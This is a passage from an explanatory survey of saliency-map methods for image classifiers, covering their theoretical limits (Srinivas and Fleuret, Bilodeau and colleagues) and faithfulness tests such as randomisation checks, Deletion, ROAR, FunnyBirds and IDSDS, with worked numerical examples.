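Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell's value belongs to the square of the image beneath it, although the cell depends on a wider area. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition*, object that no complete theory links the bright area of an enlarged activation map to the part of the image that the decision depends on. They are criticizing a group of prototype networks, but CAM and Grad-CAM use the same enlargement step.

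### The kind of feature

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, with weights of 1 for stripes and 2 for yellow, the top-left cell scored 4 from stripes alone. It would also score 4 with values of 0 for stripes and 2 for yellow. That change would leave the map at 4, 3, 0 and 2 and the logit at 2.25, but it would cut the stripes' share of the score from five ninths to one ninth.

This matters for predicting what the network will do with another picture. If the two channels respond only to what they are named for, converting the photograph to black and white leaves the striped cell at 4 and lowers the yellow cell to 0. A reader can't tell from the heatmap which cell will change. The ambiguity is far greater in ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels.

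Adding up the channels can also hide conflicting evidence. If the class had a weight of −2 for yellow, a cell with 4 for stripes and 2 for yellow would score 4 − 4 = 0. It would look the same as a patch of empty sky, despite containing strong evidence both for and against the class.

Borycki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a hognose snake. The Grad-CAM and LRP maps mark areas of the picture, whereas the example patches from their method, EPIC, pick out shapes, colours, textures and the area around the snake's eye. They chose the picture to promote EPIC, so it's weak evidence that EPIC's patches are right. However, the arithmetic above supports their criticism of the maps.

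Printing a separate map for every channel would recover the missing information, but it would leave the reader with 2,048 unlabelled maps. Methods that use concepts or prototypes are meant to produce a shorter list whose entries have a recognisable meaning.

### How features combine

Suppose one network labels a bird "goldfinch" only if it detects both a black wing and a yellow breast. A second network needs only one of the two. Both networks give a full score of 1 to a picture that shows the wing and the breast.

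| | Needs both parts | Needs either part |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one visible | 0 | 1 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop when only one part is covered | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one network gives an image a score of 1 only when two parts are both visible, while another gives a score of 1 when either part is visible. Both otherwise give 0. SHAP reveals the parts in each possible order and averages how much each part raises the score. The part revealed second raises the score from 0 to 1 in the first network, and the part revealed first does so in the second. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP produces identical maps for an image containing both parts, even though the networks follow different rules. Covering one part at a time distinguishes the networks, but the second network's map is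 then blank because the part left visible keeps the score at 1.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched real pictures for such alternatives, which they called minimal sufficient explanations. A region is sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when it receives only that region, and minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. Their program divides a picture into 7 by 7 patches and uses an ordinary saliency map to pick several promising ones. It then adds patches one at a time, runs the network on each candidate region with the rest of the picture blacked out, and keeps the candidates with the highest scores. They tested this with a VGG network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. Regions of that size chosen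 by Grad-CAM were sufficient for only about 50%.

It is less clear how many images have several such regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per image if the regions may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. But their breakdown for the widest search shows only one region for 79% of images without overlap, and for 59% with one shared patch, which is too many to fit those averages. On the less favourable count, about 18% of images, or around 9,000, have two or more separate regions. For these images, a single highlighted region would omit another that the network could have used instead.

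Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. They place three sufficient regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region they show the versions with one patch removed, along with the network's confidence in each, and they keep removing patches until the confidence drops below 40%. The top row is an OR, because any of the three regions is enough, and each region is an AND of its patches. A large drop in confidence along a branch means that the removed patch matters a lot in that combination.

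This reading assumes that revealing more of the picture never lowers the score, which isn't always true. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) show pictures for which the network is more confident given a few patches than given the whole image. The graph also depends on how the software fills the hidden parts. When Shitole and colleagues used blur instead of black, more images had small sufficient regions. They suspect that the edges of the black areas lower the network's confidence.

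Networks also differ in how they combine parts. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on 5,000 ImageNet images with 13 networks of similar size and accuracy. They then removed patches from the sufficient regions and counted the remaining subsets that kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet-50 averaged 297 such subsets per image, compared with 5,360 for ConvNeXt-T and 7,268 for the transformer Swin-T. ResNet-50's confidence therefore tends to drop sharply when part of a sufficient region is removed, while confidence falls gradually in the other two. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to normalization, the step that rescales values between layers, rather than to the choice between convolution and attention.

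In an earlier comparison using pictures with half their regions missing, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% correctly, but ResNet-50 only 0.1%. A reader cannot predict such a failure from a heatmap of the intact picture.

### The comparison with other classes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps of one photograph of a Siberian husky. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first might find it a sensible explanation. Rudin therefore considers it misleading to demonstrate a method with maps for the correct class alone. If the maps for all classes were identical, the map for the correct class would look just as convincing on a network that was always wrong.

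Rudin expects an image's saliency maps for different classes to look similar often, because the maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. However, her paper gives only one example photograph and doesn't measure how often this happens. Attention rollout produces the same map for every class, but CAM and Grad-CAM maps can differ between classes.

Even class-specific maps can look alike after rescaling. Suppose a rival class in the 2 by 2 example has weights of 0.5 for stripes and 1 for yellow, half those of the original class. Its CAM values are 2, 1.5, 0 and 1, also half the original ones, so the two maps look identical once the plotting software rescales each of them. The logits are 2.25 for the original class and 1.125 for its rival, which gives probabilities of about 75% and 25%. Both heatmaps are faithful to the head's computation, but a reader can't tell from them which class scored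 higher. Printing the logits, or using the same colour scale for both maps, would fix this.

### What would change the answer

Shitole and colleagues tested whether people can use a saliency map to predict how a network responds when parts of a picture are hidden. Sixty engineering students each answered ten questions about pictures from ImageNet. Each question showed two copies of a picture with different parts hidden, and the student had to choose the copy that the network would classify with more confidence. Students who saw Grad-CAM maps got 5.3 answers right on average, and those who saw maps from I-GOS, another saliency method, got 5.4. Students would average 5 by guessing. Those who saw structured attention graphs got 8.6, although they took longer.

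*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary from the same group, reports that neither kind of heatmap significantly changed scores compared with no explanation, though both slightly lowered the average. The questions suited the graphs, which list the network's confidence for partly hidden pictures and highlighted the relevant entries when a student clicked on an answer. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores dropped when the researchers removed either the clicking or the lower levels of the graph. The experiment is therefore better evidence that heatmaps leave out information than that the graphs would help with other tasks.

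Part of the difficulty is that the features to which the score is most sensitive need not be the ones that contributed most to it. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which Integrated Gradients measures contribution and gets the order of sensitivity wrong. A continuous version of their function is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3x_2+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$$

When both inputs are above 1, this simplifies to $3x_1+x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

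| Input | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same rule applies at all three points, but the second input appears more important at the first point, the two appear equally important at the second, and the first input appears more important at the third. The attributions also reflect the start of the path, where both inputs are below 1 and the second matters more. They correctly divide up the change in output from the baseline, but someone who used the first row to decide which input to alter would pick the wrong one.

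Srinivas and Fleuret proved that this conflict is unavoidable, in general, for any map with one value per input. Their result concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include ordinary ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible pictures into regions and applies one linear rule in each:

$$f(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i\qquad\text{for }x\text{ in region }i$$

With $D$ input values, the rule consists of $D$ weights and one constant. The proof uses two requirements for the map $S$. Weak dependence means that $S$ stays the same throughout a region and depends only on $w_i$ and $b_i$, so it describes the rule that applies there. Completeness means that one fixed formula $\phi$ recovers the output from the map and the picture:

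$$\phi(S(x),x)=f(x)$$

The formula can use the map in any way. This is a looser condition than the completeness of Integrated Gradients, whose attributions must add up to the change in score.

Suppose a method meets both requirements. By weak dependence, it turns the $D+1$ numbers of each rule into the $D$ numbers of a map. Because there is one number too few, two different rules $(w,b)$ and $(w',b')$ must share the same map. Completeness then requires the formula to give the correct output for both rules, whichever picture in the region it receives:

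$$w^\top x+b=\phi(S,x)=w'^\top x+b'$$

Two different linear rules can agree on some pictures, but not on every picture in an open region.

For example, the one-input rules $2x+3$ and $2x+5$ have the same slope, so a map that contains only the slope doesn't show whether the output at $x=1$ is 5 or 7. A map that contains the output instead depends on $x$ as well as the rule. Under $2x+3$, it changes from 5 to 7 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2.

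Counting the numbers is enough only if the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant, a condition the published proof doesn't state. Without that condition, a map could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. The theorem wouldn't rule out such a map, but nobody could read it.

The result also covers maps that explain only the difference from a baseline, when the picture and the baseline lie in different regions. If they lie in the same region, the constants cancel and the weights alone give the difference. Another exception is a ReLU network without any constants, where $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^\top x$ and the plain gradient satisfies both requirements. ResNet-50 is not such a network, because its normalization steps add constants. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, because the softmax in their attention steps is not piecewise linear.

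The theorem is narrower than it may sound. It doesn't show that saliency maps are false, and a user could satisfy both requirements by printing the $D$ weights and the constant next to them. For ResNet-50 that means 150,529 numbers instead of 150,528. The extra number can stand for a large share of the score, though. Srinivas and Fleuret break it down into contributions from the constants inside the network:

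$$f(x)=\nabla_x f(x)^\top x+\nabla_b f(x)^\top b$$

Here $b$ lists all those constants, including the ones from normalization, which the researchers found were often much larger than the explicit bias parameters. The full list of gradients meets both requirements. For display, they combine it into a single heatmap called FullGrad, which they acknowledge cannot meet both either.

Even with the complete rule for a region, you can't tell how large a change to the picture would alter the label. The rule's weights apply only within that region, and the map doesn't show where the region ends.

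### When the location is enough

These omissions don't matter much for some questions. Rudin grants that saliency maps can help determine which parts of an image a classifier ignores. They can also show that a classifier relies on something it should ignore.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well on the test set, so their accuracy gave no cause for suspicion. But for one photograph, the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source.

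About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* calls it a copyright tag and says it was a stronger sign of a horse to the Fisher vector classifier than the horses themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing the pictures. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

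Location alone was enough here because a person could see what was in the corner and knew that it shouldn't affect the label. The map didn't have to show whether the classifier responded to the letters, their colour or their contrast with the background. If the classifier had relied on brown fur instead, the map would have highlighted the horse and looked reassuring, even though the classifier might have failed on white horses.

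People can also overlook a fault that is visible on the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy, which computes heatmaps for a set of pictures, shrinks them and groups similar ones. It sorted the Fisher vector maps for horses into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, two highlighted tags in pictures of different orientations, and the fourth highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment.

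SpRAy then revealed that the neural network had learned to treat padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports SpRAy's finding.

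### Stating the question a map answers

Elisha and colleagues argue that people misread maps partly because nobody states which question a map answers. They classify saliency maps along two lines. A map can explain a class on its own or against an alternative, and it can concern a single class or a group such as all cars. Most existing methods can produce every type, because the user only needs to change the score that the method explains. Write $f_A$ for the score of "sports car" and $f_B$ for that of "convertible":

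| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | $f_A$ |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | $f_A-f_B$ |
| Why sports car and not another car? | $f_A$ minus the sum over the other cars |
| Why car? | The sum over all cars |
| Why car and not truck? | The sum over all cars minus the sum over all trucks |

The groups come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and each contains at least five ImageNet classes. Elisha and colleagues drop Grad-CAM's final ReLU for contrastive maps because negative values in these maps show evidence for the alternative.

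The third row can mislead because its combined score takes the sports car score and subtracts the sum of the scores for the other nine classes in the car group. Suppose a channel responds to wheels and has a weight of 1 for each of the ten classes. If the scores are logits, the channel's weight in the combined score is 1 − 9 = −8, so wheels appear as strong evidence against a sports car, although they don't favour any car over another. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores instead would give the channel a weight of zero.

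Elisha and colleagues used a separate faithfulness measure for each type of contrastive or group question. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 42.58 for questions like "Why car?" but only 4.52 for questions like "Why sports car and not another car?". They infer that groups are easier to explain than the differences within a group. This is plausible, since similar classes share many features, but the gap between the scores doesn't show it because the two measures use different formulas.

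## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Researchers can't check a saliency map against a correct answer, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels the network relied on. They instead test for properties a faithful map should have, such as changing when the network changes or marking the pixels whose removal lowers the class score. All of these tests have known flaws. The quickest need only the trained network and some images, while the more careful ones require extra training or artificial images.

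### Randomising the weights

The first test is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They randomized the weights in 17 stages, from the output towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. By the end, all the learned weights are gone, so a map that still looks the same can't reflect what the network learned.

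"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed its tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, and it produces crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

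Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single layer of one 3 by 3 filter to explain why edges appear in saliency maps. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. Along an edge, the pattern and the gradient are different, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

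A second version of the test randomises the labels instead. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than chance. Applied to this network, Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten zero.

The result of the weight test depends on how one compares the maps. With Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are. The maps from these two methods seemed to change little when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost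 as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Grad-CAM passed the test, but that result also depends on the measure. On SSIM, a standard score for the visual similarity of two images, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed the test.

Later papers raised more serious objections. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can determine whether a method passes. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so correct maps for a trained and an untrained network may both trace the digit. To make the correct maps differ, they joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one of two groups of classes. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves of the picture for the random network but only the espresso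 for the trained one. The method, which had failed in 2018, therefore passed, although Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example pictures.

A second objection concerns noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in the SSIM formula, which compares maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

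Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A saliency method that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore pass easily. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why the plain gradient does well.

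Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in the image, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map therefore leaves the lake dark both before and after the randomisation. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry values past each block of layers. When the researchers randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, so the network itself had not changed much.

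These arguments would explain why two tests conflict. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly when Binder and colleagues randomise the weights, but clearly beat the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blur parts of the picture and measure the effect on the output. Binder helped invent LRP and so has a stake in the result, but the argument about noise follows from the formula.

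Two repairs come from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing it, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's entropy, a measure of how widely its values are spread:

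$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat e)$ that of the map for the randomised network. On this score no method was best across the networks and datasets that Hedström and colleagues tried.

Randomising the weights can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but it can't show that a method is faithful or rank the methods that pass. Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, runs the 2018 test on a new transformer, ignoring signs in both similarity measures. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but random dots would also have produced low similarity.

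### Deleting pixels in order

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing the highest-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly. The Deletion test replaces pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class score as more are replaced. A smaller area under the curve means a better map. Bach and colleagues used an early version of this test on handwritten digits in their paper on LRP. The Insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area means a better map.

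The Deletion test has to replace each removed pixel with some value, and the choice can determine which saliency method ranks highest. In *Back to the Baseline* (2024, posted online in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues ran the test with more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using 11 ways to fill in the removed pixels. Some used one value throughout, such as zero or the average, and others added noise, shuffled nearby pixels or kept part of the picture's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill-in, so a researcher who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a fill-in that puts it near the top.

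Even in a linear model, the choice of fill-in can change which pixel matters more. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, and another has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.1. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 0.9, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only 0.2. If the fill-in instead shifts each pixel by 0.5, the score changes by 0.5 for the first pixel and by 1.0 for the second.

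Picard and colleagues give two proofs of this for linear models. In the first, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible Deletion score when the fill-in is zero. In the second, the fill-in adds uniform noise, and the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The second statement seems to contain a slip, because the printed noise lies between 0 and 1. Adding it would raise the model's output wherever the weight is positive, so the best order for Deletion would be the reverse. Either way, the size of each change depends only on the weight, so the optimal ranking differs from the one for zeros.

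The rankings from Insertion varied much less. But Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill-in, and most of the area under its curve builds up before the picture looks normal again. Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features for each altered picture were from those of its nearest training picture. By this measure, about 80% of the Insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, while most of the Deletion score came from pictures that still resembled it. A method can therefore do well on Insertion by making a strange picture familiar in as few steps as possible.

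None of the standard fill-ins removed information effectively while keeping the pictures familiar to the network. The network also assigned confident labels to pictures made entirely of fill-in. Filling the gaps with a generative model can make an accurate map score badly. Suppose a network labels a dog "husky" because of the snow behind it, and the map correctly marks the snow. If the generative model replaces the snow with more snow, the "husky" score stays high, as if the marked region didn't matter.

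Picard and colleagues propose replacing deleted pixels with those of an image made for each network, optimised so that the input to the last layer is zero. This removes more information than the usual replacements do when the altered images are equally unusual, but there is still no independent evidence that it ranks saliency methods correctly.

The Deletion test also uses the same map throughout, although the map describes the intact photograph and almost all of that photograph is gone near the end of the test. Hesse and colleagues instead recomputed the map after every step. Ignoring signs had improved the scores of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients when the map was fixed, but the versions that kept the signs scored best when it was updated. The standard advice to take absolute values may partly result from computing the map only once.

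### Retraining after the deletion

If covering part of a picture lowers the classifier's score, the covered part may have mattered, or the network may simply perform badly on pictures with grey holes. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to distinguish these explanations. The experimenter computes saliency maps for all the pictures, removes a fixed share of each picture's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and trains a new network on the damaged pictures. If the new network has low accuracy on damaged test pictures even though it was trained on pictures with holes, the removed pixels held information that it could not get from the rest of the picture.

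But the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Suppose a method marks exactly the pixels that belong to a heron. Removing them leaves a grey silhouette with long legs and a long neck, which the new network can learn to recognise. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method scores poorly even though it located the bird precisely, and a less precise method that leaves ragged holes may score better.

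Hesse and colleagues, who describe this leak, add that ROAR retrains separate networks for each saliency method, so the test no longer compares explanations of a single model. Retraining can also make a faithful map look useless, because the test measures a different network from the one the map explains. If the original network used the beak but not the equally distinctive feet, a faithful map marks the beak. The new network is trained on images without the beak, so it learns to use the feet and remains accurate, which the test counts against the map.

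### Birds with removable parts

Artificial pictures avoid both the grey holes and the leak. In FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, a program draws cartoon birds from separate parts, so it can draw the same bird without its beak and leave no hole. The experimenter removes one part at a time, records how the network's output changes and checks whether the saliency map gives the most importance to the parts whose removal had the largest effect.

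Results for the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds may not carry over to photographs. Integrated Gradients does better on FunnyBirds with a zero baseline than with a uniform one, but Hesse and colleagues found the reverse for ImageNet photographs. All 19 versions of saliency methods in their comparison score between 0.479 and 0.587, so small differences decide the order.

### Blanking one patch at a time

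For their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues wanted a test that works on real photographs, shows the network nothing unfamiliar and leaks nothing about the class. They divide each picture into 16 square patches and blank one patch at a time. For patch $m$ of picture $n$, write $a_{n,m}$ for the sum of the map's attributions inside the patch and $d_{n,m}$ for the fall in the logit of the correct class when the patch is blank. The in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, is the average rank correlation between the two lists:

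$$\text{IDSDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\big)$$

The rank correlation $r$ is 1 if the two lists put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 on average for a random map.

The earlier example with stripes and yellow can illustrate the calculation. Its four patches have CAM values of 4, 3, 0 and 2, and we assume that blanking them one at a time lowers the logit by 2.0, 2.5, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

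| Patch | Attribution | Rank | Fall in logit | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | −1 |
| Top right | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, and for four patches the formula for the rank correlation gives

$$r=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.8$$

If the first two falls had been 2.5 and 2.0, the correlation would have been 1. It would still have been 1 if the map had given the top-left patch a value of 400, because the correlation depends only on the order of the values. IDSDS tests whether the map is faithful about which places matter, so it does not measure explanatory coarseness. Even a perfect score would not show whether the top-left patch mattered for its stripes or its yellow.

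To prepare the network for blank patches, Hesse and colleagues first train it for another 30 epochs (passes through the training pictures), with one random patch blank in half of the pictures. This took about seven hours for a ResNet-50. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class. All saliency methods are then tested on the same network, unlike in ROAR.

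After this extra training, the score applies to a slightly different network from the one the user started with. The difference seems small. The training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its accuracy when the researchers blanked whichever patch did the most damage from 41.94% to 53.97%. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the old and new ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

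Hesse and colleagues also ran the older tests on a ResNet-50, and the results show how much the choice of test matters. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Deletion in order | One patch, no extra training | IDSDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
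| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM scores highest on both tests in which the network wasn't trained on images with holes. Once the network has been trained with blank patches, Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline scores higher than Grad-CAM. This suggests that part of Grad-CAM's lead came from how a network responds to holes it wasn't trained on.

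The IDSDS ranking is far steadier than the Deletion ranking in Picard and colleagues' experiments. Hesse and colleagues repeated the test with random noise and then blur instead of zeros, and the new rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original. They trained the network separately for each fill-in, so it had adapted to the missing patches, and they tried only three fill-ins, whereas Picard and colleagues tried 11. The number of patches also had little effect on the ranking, but it did affect the scores. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low and too close together to be of much use.

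The best general-purpose method reached a weak correlation of about 0.25 on a ResNet-50. Two networks designed for explanation did better. A ResNet-50 built with B-cos layers, which push the weights to line up with the input, reached 0.314. BagNet-33, which computes class scores for small patches separately and averages them, reached 0.797.

Some of BagNet's lead probably comes from the match between its design and the test. Blanking one patch at a time fully explains a network's behaviour only if the patches contribute independently, as BagNet's nearly do. An ordinary ResNet can combine distant parts of the picture. If it can recognise a goldfinch from either the wing or the breast alone, like the network in the earlier example, the test records no fall when either patch is blanked. A map that reasonably divided the credit between the two patches would not be rewarded for it. Hesse and colleagues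 acknowledge that the score ignores combinations, but argue that any explanation must simplify and that no single degree of simplification is correct.

A score of 0.25 thus means that someone who used the map to guess which patch would lower the logit most would often guess wrong, not that the map is 25% true. These wrong guesses are a serious limitation for a user who plans to cover or edit parts of a picture.

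### Scores for different networks

Each score depends only on the order of patches within a picture, so Hesse and colleagues can also compare networks. For most saliency methods, scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and a wider ResNet-50 also scored lower than the standard one. VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16 scored lower. On ViT-B/16, the best methods were Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline and the relevance method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, while attention rollout ranked in the middle.

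Removing the normalisation layers from ResNet-50 improved every method's score, and removing the remaining constants improved almost all the scores again. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's argument that saliency maps can't fully account for such constants. The two changes together reduced accuracy from 76.92% to 73.28%.

Another result is harder to interpret. Maps for the logit scored higher than maps for the probability, and Hesse and colleagues recommend using the logit. But their test measures falls in the logit, so maps for the probability, which explain a different quantity, are likely to score worse. A fair test of those maps would measure falls in the probability, just as Elisha and colleagues use separate measures for contrastive maps.

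Across the networks, the best score that any method achieved tended to fall as accuracy rose. BagNet-33 has the highest score and an accuracy of 68.37%, while ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 82.74% and scores poorly. Hesse and colleagues describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The evidence is weaker than this description suggests, because most of the networks are variants of ResNet, and BagNet-33 and ViT-B/16 differ in many ways besides accuracy. There are also exceptions. The B-cos ResNet-50 is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary version, but its explanations score higher than any method achieves on the ordinary one.

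### The impossibility theorems

Better tests can show how well a method does on average, but they can't remove a limitation that some methods have. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*PNAS*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues treat a saliency map as evidence for answering a yes-or-no question about the network. They prove that for some questions, answers based on certain maps may be no better than random guesses.

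The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline, and linear if the map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. The theorems also assume that the network comes from a sufficiently varied family of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

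An example with a single input shows how the argument works. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2, and compare two functions:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 2 in both cases. But at $x=2$, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. Suppose a user who sees the attribution of 2 is asked whether a small increase in the input would raise the score, and says "yes" with probability $p$. The answer is right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1-p$ for $g$. Averaged over the two functions, the user is right half the time whatever the value of $p$, the same as tossing a coin.

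The same problem can occur with a whole image. If a score is a sum of functions of one pixel each, Integrated Gradients and SHAP treat each pixel separately, and any of those functions could be replaced by one with the opposite slope without changing the map. This requires a family of possible networks varied enough to contain both versions. If the family contained only straight lines through the origin, an attribution of 2 at $x=2$ could only mean a slope of 1, so the problem would disappear.

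The theorems show that a method can fail at a question, and Bilodeau and colleagues report that their result applies to neural networks on real data, but this doesn't mean that every map misleads. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the slope in the example correctly, or Grad-CAM, whose final ReLU breaks linearity. The exact division of a ResNet's logit among the cells of its feature map is also accurate as a description of the head alone, because the head is a linear function of that feature map.

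A simple alternative is to run the network again. Raising the input from 2 to 2.1 gives 2.1 for $f$ and 1.9 for $g$, so one extra run answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such brute-force checks can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients once the user has settled on a specific question, such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the source tag on the horse photographs this way.

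They could do that because a heatmap had already drawn their attention to the tag. In 2022 Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim examined what happens when the user doesn't know which fault to look for. They planted misleading cues in training pictures, trained networks to rely on them, and checked whether several kinds of post-hoc explanation, including saliency maps, exposed the cues. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know about the cue, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some saliency maps also pointed to a planted cue that the network did not use.

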